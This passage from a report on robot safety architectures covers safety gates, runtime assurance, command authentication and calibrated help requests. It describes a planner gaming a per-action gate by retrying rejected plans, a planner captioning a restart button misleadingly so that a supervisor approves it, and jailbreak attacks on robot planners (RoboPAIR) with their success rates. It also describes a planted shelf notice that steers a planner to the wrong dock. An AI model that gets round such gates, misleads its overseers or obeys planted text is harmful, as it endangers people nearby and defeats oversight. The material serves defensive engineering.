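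A larger α lets the robot slow down later and harder, but the brakes limit how large α can be. To follow the rule, the robot has to decelerate at α times its speed. With α at 2, that means 2 m/s² from full speed, the most the warehouse robot's brakes can do. With α at 3, it would need 3 m/s², so the calculation would no longer guarantee safety. The simple version also ignores the controller's delay, so the engineer needs to add some distance for that.

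A moving person is harder to handle. If they walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s from 1.2 metres away, the condition requires the robot to back away at 0.9 m/s, but there may be a shelf behind it. The designer then has to accept a weaker condition, such as requiring the robot to be standing still when the person reaches it.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes barrier functions as fast to compute and minimally invasive, and reports that researchers have added them to VLAs to prevent collisions.

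### One gate for the plan and one for the motion

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for two gates, using the example of a robot that keeps its distance and moves slowly but still hands someone a knife blade first. The decision gate sends an unsuitable plan back for replanning, and the action gate can filter motion commands as a last resort. A monitoring layer gives both gates estimates of risk from the robot's perception, planning and control.

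An action gate can't detect a harmful purpose or a mistake in the task, and it needs a list of unsafe conditions and a good model of how the robot moves. A decision gate can't guarantee what happens physically once the robot starts moving. If it uses a language model, it can also produce false information or be manipulated. Kim and colleagues want both gates to be separate from the planner, so that engineers can test and update them independently and the planner can't bypass them. Their position paper argues for this architecture but doesn't test it.

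An alternative is to train the planner itself to be safe. This improves typical behaviour, but if the training fails in a new situation, nothing outside the model prevents an unsafe action. Catastrophic failures are also rare in real training data, so the model has few examples of the most important cases to learn from.

### RoboGuard, from a written rule to a checked plan

RoboGuard is a decision gate that researchers have tested in some detail. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built it for robots whose language model plans with tool calls, such as an order to go to a named place. It works like this:

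1. Before the robot starts, the designer writes the safety rules in plain language. The tests used three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid areas that may be hazardous.
2. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of places and objects and the connections between them.
3. A second language model reads the rules, the map and a description of what the robot can do. It never sees the user's request, so a malicious user can't talk it round. It reasons through the rules one at a time and works out what each means in this building.
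4. It writes the results in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. If a person is standing in region 2, a suitable constraint might be G ¬goto(region_2), where G means "always" and ¬ means "not".
5. Ordinary software joins the constraints into one formula and turns it into an automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states. It feeds in the proposed plan one action at a time and looks at the state in which the automaton ends.
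6. If that state is an acceptable one, the plan goes ahead. If not, RoboGuard puts a specification made only of the safety constraints in its place.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the result as following the original plan as far as safety allows. However, their published algorithm either keeps the whole plan or drops it, so a plan with nine harmless steps and one forbidden step would lose all ten. They also prove that the output satisfies the constraints whatever plan comes in. The proof covers only the last two steps of the process, so safety still depends on the second language model having written the right constraints.

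The tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, knocking a shelf onto a bystander and colliding with a person. They used ten wordings of each and ran all 70 requests in three simulated settings, which gave 210 trials for each method of attack. The strongest method was RoboPAIR, a program that writes prompts to get round a model's trained refusals.

| How the harmful request reached the planner | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
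| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a fixed deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with RoboGuard's internal state and the map | Not applicable | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. The robot completed all of its safe tasks in both settings, but there were only ten, too few to show much about how often RoboGuard would interfere with ordinary work.

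The failures came from the second language model. It missed some constraints that involved a complicated order of events or depended on context, such as the fact that a hammer can also be a weapon. In one set of tests, removing step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate of attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%. The planner and RoboGuard both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model would probably write better constraints, but attackers would have newer models too.

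### Whether the planner still matters

A gate is attractive because the safety argument can rest on it alone, so engineers could retrain or replace the planner without proving the robot safe again. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is true. The paper is a draft and entirely mathematical, but it identifies a problem with a common kind of gate.

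Suppose a gate examines each proposed action separately and wrongly accepts 5% of the dangerous ones. A planner that receives a rejection usually tries something else. If it proposes ten dangerous actions and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 0.40

With 50 proposals, the chance that the gate approves at least one unsafe plan is 92%. The planner doesn't need to be malicious, because these models normally try again after a rejection. The increase is smaller if the gate tends to repeat the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues' decision gate sends rejected plans back for replanning, so it has this weakness if its verdicts come from a model that judges each plan separately.

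The solution is for the gate to compute the complete set of acceptable actions before it checks the planner's choice. Engineers then have to limit the chance that the set contains a dangerous action. A barrier function already works this way. At 1.2 metres, it accepts any approach speed up to 0.7 m/s, however many times the planner requests 1.0 m/s. RoboGuard also generates its constraints without using the plan, so repeated attempts can't loosen them. A planner may still find a gap in the constraints, which could be why attackers did slightly better when they had access to RoboGuard's internals.

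Wan and colleagues show that, with such a gate, the probability of breaking the safety requirement is at most

Γ + Σε + η

Here Γ is the chance that the robot's true situation ever falls outside the range its sensors indicate. Each ε is the chance that the gate's own calculation goes wrong at one step, which is zero if the calculation is a fixed rule that engineers have checked. The last term, η, is the remaining risk in the fallback's design. The planner doesn't appear in the formula, and the limit holds even if someone swaps in a hostile planner halfway through a task.

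The guarantee holds only if every command passes through the gate and the gate doesn't relax its checks when the planner reports high confidence, since a bad planner could report high confidence all the time. The guarantee also covers only the requirement the engineers wrote down, so a proof that the robot never comes within 0.5 metres of anyone doesn't cover what it is carrying.

So the claim that the planner stops mattering is right only for the limits that the gate enforces, and only as long as the gate has good information. The planner still determines whether the robot does anything useful, and a robot with a poor planner and a strict gate will spend much of its time stopped.

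### When the gate has the wrong picture

A barrier function won't slow the robot down for a person if it isn't given that person's location. Ravichandran and colleagues list an accurate map as RoboGuard's first requirement, and the failed kidney operations show how acting on outdated information can lead to failure.

If the sensors give a distance with a known error, the gate can use the shortest distance within that error. With an error of up to 0.2 metres, the person measured at 1.2 metres may be at 1.0, so the gate should allow an approach of 0.5 m/s instead of 0.7. Delay has a similar effect. If the gate ran in the data centre, the image would take 0.15 seconds to arrive and the corrected command another 0.15 to return. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 0.48 of the 0.7 metres of room, leaving only 0.22, so an action gate should run on the robot.

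Another defence is a separate source of information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea of a simple backup to perception as well as control. Copies of a learned component tend to fail together, so the paper favours different algorithms or kinds of sensor. A laser scanner can't tell a person from a box, but it can detect any solid object in the robot's path, which is enough to stop the robot.

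Some uncertainty remains whatever the design. Imagine a pan that may be hot or cold and looks the same to the robot's camera. Wan and colleagues prove that for any gate

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

where ᾱ is the highest acceptable chance that the gate permits something dangerous, β is the chance that it refuses a harmless action, and δ measures how well the sensors can tell the two situations apart, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If the robot may wrongly pick up a hot pan at most 1% of the time and the camera can't distinguish them, the gate has to refuse at least 99% of cold pans. No cleverer gate can avoid this. The designer can fit a temperature sensor, make sure that hot pans never come within reach, or have the robot handle every pan as if it were hot.

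### Hazards that nobody wrote down

An action gate enforces only the limits that engineers thought of. Kim and colleagues give the example of a soft toy on a hot stove, which breaks no rule about speed, force or distance. Nobody can list every such combination for a general-purpose robot.

RoboGuard uses a language model to derive specific constraints from general rules. This clearly helps, since three short rules were enough to block nearly all the attacks in the tests. But the model still has to recognise the hazard, and sometimes it doesn't, as in the hammer example. *Your Model Already Knows* cites work by Brunke and colleagues that links this kind of knowledge to the motion itself, using barrier functions to enforce constraints based on what objects are as well as where they are.

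General physical limits also give some protection against hazards that nobody foresaw. A robot that moves slowly and presses gently does less damage whatever its mistake, although this wouldn't save the toy on the stove. The designer can also forbid everything except listed tasks with listed objects. This makes the robot safer but removes much of the flexibility that was the reason for using a learned planner. That loss is probably acceptable in a warehouse but may not be in a home.

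### Permitted steps that add up to harm

A robot might block one of a building's two fire exits with a trolley and later block the other with a pallet. Each movement is slow, avoids people and fits the task, but together they trap everyone inside. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue that safety is a property of the whole interaction, not of each output. Their cases are conversations, such as autism therapy at home, where a system can drift into harmful behaviour through replies that are each acceptable, but the same reasoning applies to a robot's movements.

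Temporal logic can express some of these rules because it describes sequences of events. A designer could require that at least one exit always stays clear, or that the robot never enters the kitchen after the waste room without stopping at the washing station. The gate then needs to keep a record across plans, since one job might block the first exit and another job, several hours later, might block the second.

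*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a filter that checks whether a command would still let the vehicle pass its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget. Most filters for vehicles check whether the next manoeuvre is safe. A similar mission-level check could stop a warehouse robot from accepting a job that would leave it unable to reach its charger.

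Both methods require someone to have described the bad outcome in advance, and the problem is worse with several robots. If one robot blocks the first exit and another blocks the second, neither robot's gate has enough information to stop it. Wan and colleagues restrict their proof to a single gate and note that several gates would need a new analysis. The building would need a shared record of where things are, and the rule about exits would have to be applied to that record.

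### Limits that staff switch off

Factory workers have long known how to hold a guard-door switch closed with a spare magnet or a piece of tape, and a software limit is often easier to defeat. People are more tempted to disable a gate the more often it stops the machine needlessly. If the warehouse robot had to stay a metre away from people in an aisle 1.5 metres wide, it could never pass anyone, and somebody would soon change the setting.

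Wan and colleagues treat this as a matter of probability. If the planner can reach the motors directly some fraction of the time, the gate's guarantee doesn't apply during that time, however good the gate is. They don't estimate how often people create such a bypass, which probably depends on the workplace.

The best remedy is to make the limits less annoying without weakening them. In Wan and colleagues' analysis, better sensing lets the gate safely accept more actions. In the warehouse, reducing the sensor error from 0.2 metres to 0.05 would raise the permitted approach speed at 1.2 metres from 0.5 to 0.65 m/s. A barrier function also causes less frustration than a full stop, because the robot keeps moving. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier system in which the safe controller sends some information back to the complex one, which reduces unnecessary takeovers. Kim and colleagues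 suggest coordinating how cautious perception, planning and control are, because the robot may hardly move if each layer adds its own allowance for the same uncertainty.

Some jobs still need an exception, such as freeing a robot stuck against a rack. An official override is better than one that staff invent. It could lift a single limit for a few minutes, cap the robot's speed at a crawl during that time, and record who used it. The planner should have no way to request or activate it. The record would also show how often staff override each limit, and one they override every day is probably in the wrong place.

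## Authenticating commands, supervisors and planners

A robot can restrict overrides, restarts and speed limit changes to staff only if it can check that a member of staff requested them. The sender's name in a message proves very little, because anyone who can reach the robot over the network can put the supervisor's name there.

In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Bonaci, Herron and colleagues studied this problem on the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery. The robot accepted valid commands from any source, so the team could take control away from the person at the console. They attributed this to an oversight that would be easy to fix. At a minimum, they want every teleoperated robot on a public network to authenticate each packet (a small unit of data sent over a network).

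A robot needs to check four things before it obeys a command:

- Authentication: did the message come from the sender it names?
- Integrity: is the message unaltered?
- Freshness: is it recent, and not a copy of an earlier message?
- Authorisation: may this sender give this command now?

### A valid "resume" that arrives too late

A message authentication code provides both authentication and integrity. The sender and the robot share a secret key. The sender's computer calculates a short tag from the message and the key, and sends the tag with the message. The robot repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. Unlike a checksum, a valid tag cannot be calculated without the key.

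The tag protects only the data it is calculated from. If the sender calculates it from the word "resume" alone, the same tag will work next week, and on every robot with the same key. The sender therefore needs to include the robot's identity, the task, a counter and the time.

A digital signature does the same job with two keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. Signing and checking usually take more computation than a message authentication code.

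A message counter, which PROFIsafe uses against network faults, also prevents anyone from replaying a valid command they have recorded. A timestamp lets the robot reject a message that is too old.

Suppose the warehouse robot has stopped because somebody stepped into the aisle. The person leaves, and the supervisor sees a clear aisle and presses "resume". The command normally takes 0.15 seconds to arrive, but congestion delays it by two more seconds. During those two seconds, somebody else walks into the aisle, covering 3.2 metres at 1.6 m/s.

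| Check | Result for the late "resume" |
| --- | --- |
| Tag or signature | Passes, because the supervisor sent the command and nobody altered it |
| Counter | Passes, because the robot hasn't seen this number before |
| Timestamp with a limit of 0.5 seconds | Fails, provided that the two clocks agree |
| The supervisor's general right to restart the robot | Passes |

Only the timestamp shows that a genuine "resume" command has arrived late. Such delays can happen without an attacker. When a wireless link fails, ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, can keep storing messages that the receiver hasn't confirmed. According to *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026), it then releases them all in a burst when the link recovers. Every message in the burst may be genuine. Bonaci and colleagues suggest limiting how fast a robot processes commands, because a burst can make it move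 fast and jerkily. A rate limit wouldn't stop a late "resume", because it is a single message.

Timestamps also depend on the two clocks agreeing. If the robot's clock is two seconds behind the supervisor's, the late command appears to be 0.15 seconds old. The robot can avoid relying on the supervisor's clock by attaching a new random number to each image it sends. The supervisor's station returns the latest image's number with the command, and the robot uses its own clock to measure the time between sending that image and receiving the command. In the warehouse, this takes 1.8 seconds for a normal command and 3.8 seconds for the late one, so a limit of 2.5 seconds would separate them. The number also identifies the image that was on the supervisor's screen when they made the decision.

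A fresh command can still come from someone who isn't authorized to give it at that moment. If a technician has locked the robot to work under its lifting platform, the supervisor shouldn't be able to restart it, though they may at other times. After a shift change, the previous supervisor shouldn't be able to restart it either. The robot therefore has to check its own state and the current assignments as well as the sender's identity.

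### Looking after the keys

All of these checks depend on who has the keys. ROS 2 programs exchange messages on named channels called topics, usually through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a messaging standard. According to the ROS 2 documentation, developers can divide the programs into "enclaves", each with its own security policy. Each enclave has a private key and a certificate, a file that ties the enclave's identity to the matching public key. A certificate authority that all the other programs trust signs the certificate. Another signed file lists what the enclave may do.

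Anyone with the authority's private keys can create new identities and permissions. A ROS 2 design document therefore tells developers to remove those keys before they put the security files on a robot. Otherwise, someone who stole one warehouse robot could use its files to create a supervisor identity that all the others would accept.

The software that creates the keys also needs protection. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 demonstration in which tampered copies of the ROS 2 security tools leaked credentials while creating them. An outsider with those credentials could impersonate a trusted program and pass all the robot's checks.

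Changing keys frequently limits the damage if one is stolen. *AXON* (Sánchez de la Fuente, González-Santamarta et al., 2026) describes messaging software for ROS 2 that can change its message keys after every ten outgoing messages. Such frequent changes require a reliable supply of new keys, and a robot that can't get one must either stop communicating or keep using the old one. AXON is designed to stop communicating, so a robot that uses it needs a safe state to enter when communication stops.

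### Protection and defaults in telesurgery and ROS 2

In *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures*, Wang, Buehler and colleagues (2025) tell manufacturers of telesurgery systems to assume that the network between surgeon and patient is hostile. The parts of the system must authenticate each other, and the robot's traffic must be unreadable to outsiders. Most of the authors work for companies that make or connect surgical robots, so the guidelines are partly the industry's rules for itself. In *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery 2022*, the Japan Surgical Society prefers a closed network but still requires encryption between the terminals.

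Wang and colleagues also want manufacturers to check that security measures don't cause delay or unexpected movement. For example, a certificate that expires halfway through an operation shouldn't cut off the surgeon's control. Before the first incision, the system could check that every credential will stay valid until several hours after the operation's expected end.

ROS 2 has much looser defaults. Its security features can authenticate programs, detect altered messages, encrypt traffic and restrict which topics a program may use. But according to the documentation, they are off by default, even when all the security files are in place. Once a developer turns them on, a program with faulty security files will still start, but without protection, unless the developer also selects strict enforcement. These defaults probably suit a research laboratory, where people want to get a robot moving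 quickly. But in a warehouse, an update that deletes one certificate could leave a program unprotected while the robot drives normally.

AXON refuses to start if its security settings are invalid, but its default mode accepts a certificate the other party has signed itself. Outsiders who only record the traffic can't read it, but encryption doesn't authenticate the other party, so the robot may be exchanging messages with an impostor. Sánchez de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the solution to future work.

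### What security costs in latency

Many engineers expected security to make remote control too slow. *Towards 5G Enabled Tactile Robotic Telesurgery* (2018) warned that security generally causes systems to miss their delay limits or degrades the connection. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) gave some support to this view, as latency on a wired network almost doubled in some tests when ROS 2 security was turned on.

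Later measurements look better. *Comparison of Middlewares in Edge-to-Edge and Edge-to-Cloud Communication for Distributed ROS2 Systems* (2023) reports a much smaller increase. In *Impact of data compression and security devices on telesurgery systems* (2025), Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues had surgeons operate on artificial organs over a 30-kilometre link in Japan. They added devices that inspect network traffic for attacks, and also tested IPsec, a standard method of encrypting and authenticating internet traffic.

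| Test | Protection | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raven II, 2015 | Encryption on a computer between console and robot | No noticeable processor load, about 3 MB of memory |
| ROS 2, 2018 | ROS 2 security | Latency almost doubled in some cases |
| ROS 2, 2023 | ROS 2 security | Mean latency up from 72.11 to 77.35 ms |
| Telesurgery in Japan, 2025 | Traffic inspection | 0–2 ms |
| Telesurgery in Japan, 2025 | IPsec | No added latency, about 5 Mbps of bandwidth |

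The tests used different equipment and message sizes, so they don't show a trend. But all of the measured delays are small for a supervisor. The extra 5 milliseconds in the 2023 test would add 5 millimetres to the warehouse robot's stopping distance of 2.15 metres, which is too little to justify leaving stop and restart commands unprotected.

The added delay matters more inside fast control loops. According to the quadruped survey, some control topics run at 100 to 1,000 messages a second, which leaves 1 to 10 milliseconds for each message. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) compares ROS 2's own security with a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel, and finds that using both poses the greatest problem for latency. A designer can avoid much of this delay by keeping the fast loop inside the local controller and protecting the slower commands that reach it from outside.

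The Japanese test also showed a limit of general-purpose security devices. They detected a simulated attack, in which one computer probed another for openings, but failed to recognise some of the surgical robot's own packets. Morohashi and colleagues blame this partly on the secrecy of robot makers' protocols. Such a device may detect an unfamiliar computer on the network, but it can't determine whether a command to move an instrument is legitimate, so the robot has to check that itself.

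### Easy to stop, hard to restart

Wrongly accepting a stop command usually causes a delay, but a robot that wrongly accepts a restart command may injure someone. The checks for the two commands should therefore differ, at least on machines that are safe when stationary.

| | Stop | Restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may command it | Any supervisor on duty, anyone at a physical button, the planner, the robot's own sensors | The assigned supervisor, or the technician who locked the robot |
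| Age limit | None | 2.5 seconds after the image |
| Copy of an earlier command | Reject | Reject |
| State of the robot | Any | Fault gone, area clear, no lock |
| Effect | The robot goes to its safe state | The robot may move, but waits for a new plan |

A stop command still needs a counter, because otherwise somebody could record one and replay it repeatedly to halt the robot. The counter should be separate from the one for ordinary commands. With a shared counter, a delayed stop that arrived after newer driving commands would look out of date, and the robot would ignore it.

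If a robot accepted unauthenticated stop commands over a network, any outsider could put it out of use. A stop button on the robot doesn't need authentication, because the person has to be there to press it. An outsider who could send commands to the Raven II surgical robot could also keep halting it and prevent a proper reset, because it halted whenever a command asked for a movement that was too large or too fast. Stopping isn't always harmless, since a longer operation can itself harm the patient.

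If the robot authenticates each command before checking the movement it requests, an outsider can't trigger the halt by sending an excessive command. The robot should discard messages with invalid tags rather than treat them as stops. If valid messages then fail to arrive, the watchdog will stop the robot anyway. An attacker who can block the link can still cause a stop this way, and no authentication scheme can prevent that because authentication doesn't ensure that messages arrive.

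Nuisance stops take up a lot of supervisors' time even without an attacker. Suppose a warehouse has 40 robots, each stops needlessly five times a day, and a supervisor needs two minutes to check the scene and authorise each restart. Those restarts would take nearly seven hours a day. The supervisor will probably start to approve them without looking properly, which defeats the purpose of making restarts hard. Reducing false stops therefore helps make restarts safe.

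### When the planner has valid credentials and the wrong idea

The measures described so far help a robot reject commands from unauthorized senders. They don't block commands from a learned planner that has been misled by something in its surroundings, because the planner is an authorized sender.

A planner might receive a camera image of a sheet of paper on a shelf that reads "All bins to dock 4", and send the robot there. The sheet may be an old notice to staff, or somebody may have left it to cause trouble. The planner's command still has a valid authentication tag, the message is unaltered and recent, and the planner has general permission to drive the robot. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for somebody who has none.

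The planner's inputs therefore need protection as well as its outputs. In 2015, Bonaci and colleagues feared that encrypting and authenticating video would slow a surgical robot's connection too much. False video could lead even a human surgeon to make harmful movements, and a learned planner may have no other information about the scene. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) investigates whether subtle changes to the video stream could disrupt or steer a learned surgical controller. Authentication can expose changes made on the network, but it can't protect against the piece of paper on the shelf, because the image of it is genuine.

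A decision gate such as RoboGuard, from Ravichandran and colleagues, may catch some of these errors, but a trip to dock 4 may break no safety rule. The trip is wrong because nobody asked for it, and a robot can check that only if it has an independent record of requests.

### Permission for one task at a time

One such record is a signed permission for a single task. For the warehouse robot, it might contain:

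- the identities of the robot and the planner
- the task, which is to take one bin from shelf 14 to the packing table
- the area, aisles 3 to 5
- the maximum speed, 1.0 m/s
- an expiry time ten minutes from now, and a number that makes the permission valid only once

Software that the planner can't change compares each command with the permission. The permission covers only aisles 3 to 5, so the robot won't go to dock 4, whatever the planner read on the shelf.

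ROS 2's permission files don't do this by themselves, because they set permissions by topic. If a planner is allowed to send messages on the driving topic, the files don't distinguish a message that sends the robot to shelf 14 from one that sends it to dock 4. A developer has to add a check on the message's contents.

The permission has to come from a source that the misleading text can't influence. A supervisor could sign each permission, but 40 robots that each fetch 200 bins a day would need 8,000 signatures, which would take more than 22 hours at ten seconds each. It's more practical for the warehouse's order system to issue routine permissions and for the supervisor to handle exceptions. The planner must not be able to edit the orders.

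If the ten-minute permission expires while the robot is carrying a bin, the robot should stop with the bin secure or continue to an agreed waiting place. A humanoid should start on a staircase only if its permission covers the whole staircase.

This limits the damage a misled planner can do, but the planner can still take the wrong bin from shelf 14 or put the right one down badly. Narrower permissions catch more errors but also block more sensible detours, such as a route through aisle 6 when aisle 5 is full of pallets. The supervisor then has to approve more exceptions and may pay less attention to each.

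### Separate credentials for the planner and the supervisor

The planner and the supervisor should never share an identity. The planner's credentials should let it propose tasks, send movement commands within its permission and request a stop. Only the supervisor's credentials should allow a restart, a wider permission or a temporary change to a limit.

This separation is easy to lose by accident. In ROS 2, one enclave can cover several programs, and programs that start without a specified enclave share a default one. If the planner and the supervisor's control panel both use the default, they have the same certificate and permissions. Even with separate certificates, a planner that can read files on the supervisor's station may be able to copy the private key stored there.

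AXON encrypts only traffic that leaves a computer, and treats other programs on the same computer as trusted if they have sufficient privileges. This is a reasonable choice for moving large camera images quickly, but if the planner runs on the robot's own computer, the operating system has to block its access to the restart command. This is another reason to give the planner a separate computer.

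A key on the supervisor's station also identifies only the station. Identifying the person requires a login that ends when they leave, and perhaps a physical token for restarts. These measures don't show whether the person understood what they approved.

### Confirming through a second channel

For rare and risky actions, the robot can require confirmation by a route that the planner doesn't control. One model comes from telesurgery, where Wang and colleagues suggest that the console and the robot connect only with a code that the surgeon and the team beside the patient share by voice. The code's main purpose is to make sure that the surgeon controls the right robot.

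A warehouse could use something similar after a robot stops in an aisle where people work. The robot's local controller displays a four-digit code. A worker who has checked the aisle reads the code to the supervisor by radio, and the supervisor enters it with the restart command. The chance of guessing the code is 1 in 10,000, or 3 in 10,000 if the robot allows three attempts. Unlike a password, the code also shows that a person is next to the right machine.

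A planner that receives images of the display could also read the code, so the code should work only together with the supervisor's credentials. The supervisor's screen should also show the local controller's description of what the robot is about to do, not the planner's. If a misled planner writes "continue the delivery" above the button, a supervisor might confirm a trip to dock 4 without realising it.

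This takes two people's time, so it would make little sense for every bin. It seems reasonable for restarts near people, lifting a limit, and irreversible tasks.

### Recording who or what commanded each motion

After an accident, investigators need to establish whether a movement came from the planner, the supervisor, somebody at the robot or an automatic protection. Wang and colleagues require network and robot logs for each remote session. Their guidelines exclude robots that operate without direct human control, so they don't specify what to record about a model.

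For a learned planner, each log entry should include the sender's identity, the command, the permission it relied on, the time, and the result of each check. It should also include both the movement the planner requested and the one the motors carried out, because an action gate may have changed the request. If the planner requested 1.0 m/s and the gate allowed 0.7 m/s, a log with only one of those figures would mislead an investigator.

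Digital signatures work better than message authentication codes for proving to an outsider who issued a command. A message authentication code uses a key that the planner and the robot share, so either of them could have produced the code. If the planner instead signs its commands with its own private key, the robot can store a signature that it couldn't have made itself.

To reveal later changes, the robot can link the entries. It calculates

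hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and hₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint from the previous entry. If somebody edits or deletes an old entry, all the later fingerprints stop matching. A person with full control of the robot could recalculate the whole chain, so the robot should regularly send the latest signed fingerprint to a separate computer.

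A signed command shows only what the planner sent. To show what led to it, the log must also include the model's version, its instructions and the images it received. Over an eight-hour shift, 20 commands a second at 200 bytes each take up about 115 megabytes, while five images a second at 100 kilobytes each take up 14.4 gigabytes. A robot could store all its commands permanently and overwrite its images after a few days, except those linked to a stop, a refusal or a complaint.

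Current robot models don't seem close to meeting industrial requirements of this kind. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use. A language model made most of the judgements. Even the best robot model met only a fraction of the criteria. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen call for deployment systems that people can audit. For the trip to dock 4, a log without images would show a valid command from the right planner, and the investigator would never find out about the paper on the shelf.

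## When the machine calls for help, and how many machines one person can serve

If the warehouse planner had asked about the notice on the shelf, the supervisor could have told it to ignore the notice before the robot set off for dock 4. But language models often give wrong answers confidently, so telling one to "ask if unsure" doesn't achieve much. Engineers need to measure how well the model's confidence matches its results, then choose how much doubt should trigger a call for help. That choice largely determines how many calls arrive, and therefore how many people the company needs to answer them.

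### Asking when more than one option survives

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe KnowNo, a method for deciding when a language model should ask. In one of their examples, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo works like this:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. Software adds option E, for anything not on the list.
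2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software reads the probability it gives to each letter. The probability of a whole sentence would be a poor guide, because it depends heavily on the sentence's length.
3. The software drops every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses the next step or halts the robot.

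The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known error rate. Ren and colleagues collected 400 calibration cases and labelled the correct option in each. Every case gets a score

κ = 1 − p

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely. The designer picks an acceptable error rate ε, sorts the N scores from lowest to highest, and finds the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. If that score is q, the threshold is 1 − q.

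With 400 cases and an error rate of 15%, the position is 341. Suppose the 341st score is 0.80, which makes the threshold 0.20. The warehouse planner receives an order for "the blue bin" and gives a probability of 0.55 to shelf 14, 0.30 to shelf 15 and less than 0.10 to each of the others. Two shelves are above the threshold, so the robot asks. If the probabilities had been 0.85 for shelf 14 and 0.08 for shelf 15, the robot would have gone to shelf 14 without asking.

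The method works because a new case from the same source as the calibration cases is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. It falls among the lowest 341 with a probability of 341/401, or just over 85%, and in all those cases the correct option survives. Therefore

P(the correct option survives) ≥ 1 − ε

This simple version of the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold a little so that, with 99% confidence, the guarantee holds for their own set. For a task with several steps, they calibrate on whole sequences and score each by its worst step.

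The guarantee doesn't require a good model, because a bad one triggers more calls for help. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, Google's PaLM-2L chose a correct plan 87% of the time and needed help in 67% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was also correct 87% of the time but needed help in 86% of cases. Both models are several generations old, and a current one would probably need help less often. In another test, a robot arm sorted three food items with a target of only 75%, and it still requested help at least once in 92% of trials.

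However, the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, and the paper notice in the warehouse probably doesn't. If the model assigns a 95% probability to the notice being an order, only one option remains and the system doesn't call anyone. The text given to the model must also describe the scene accurately, and the robot must be able to carry out the plan. With PaLM-2L, 87% of the kitchen robot's plans were right, but it completed only 76% of its tasks. Finally, the person has to answer correctly, which a later section discusses.

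The error rate is also an average over all cases. A robot that meets a 15% target could make most of its mistakes with metal bowls. A designer who cares more about some mistakes than others would need to calibrate the robot separately for those cases.

### Asking when the situation is new or risky

A model that outputs motion directly has no list of options to count. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for robots that learn by imitating a person. The robot hands over direct control when either of two tests gives a high result.

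The novelty test uses several copies of the robot's control model, each trained on a different sample of the human demonstrations. The software gives every copy the same situation and measures how much their proposed movements differ. If they differ a lot, the situation is probably unlike anything in the demonstrations. The risk test uses a separate neural network to estimate the chance of finishing the task from the current position. It catches situations that are familiar but difficult, such as a ring wedged against the side of the cylinder it should slide over.

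The designer sets the thresholds by choosing a budget for help, such as 1% of time steps. With that budget, each threshold is the level that only 1% of the robot's earlier situations exceeded. In a simulated test, novelty triggered a handover at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Each figure is close to the budget, but together they are nearly twice as large, so staff hired to cover 1% might be too few.

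Handing control back requires a lower risk than the one that triggered the handover. Otherwise the robot could call again a moment later. Hoque and colleagues express the burden on the supervisor as

B = C(L + I)

where C is the number of handovers, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the time spent helping. Interruptions can therefore cost more than the help itself.

Ten people tried this with three simulated robots that had to put rings on cylinders. Between calls they played a memory card game as a stand-in for other work. The study compared ThriftyDAgger with two earlier methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, which trigger a handover when they predict that the robot's movement would differ too much from the person's. In a fourth condition, HG-DAgger, people did not play the card game but watched all three robots and decided when to step in.

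| Method | Handovers | Steps spent helping, out of 350 | Tasks the robots finished | Card pairs found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger (person watches) | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

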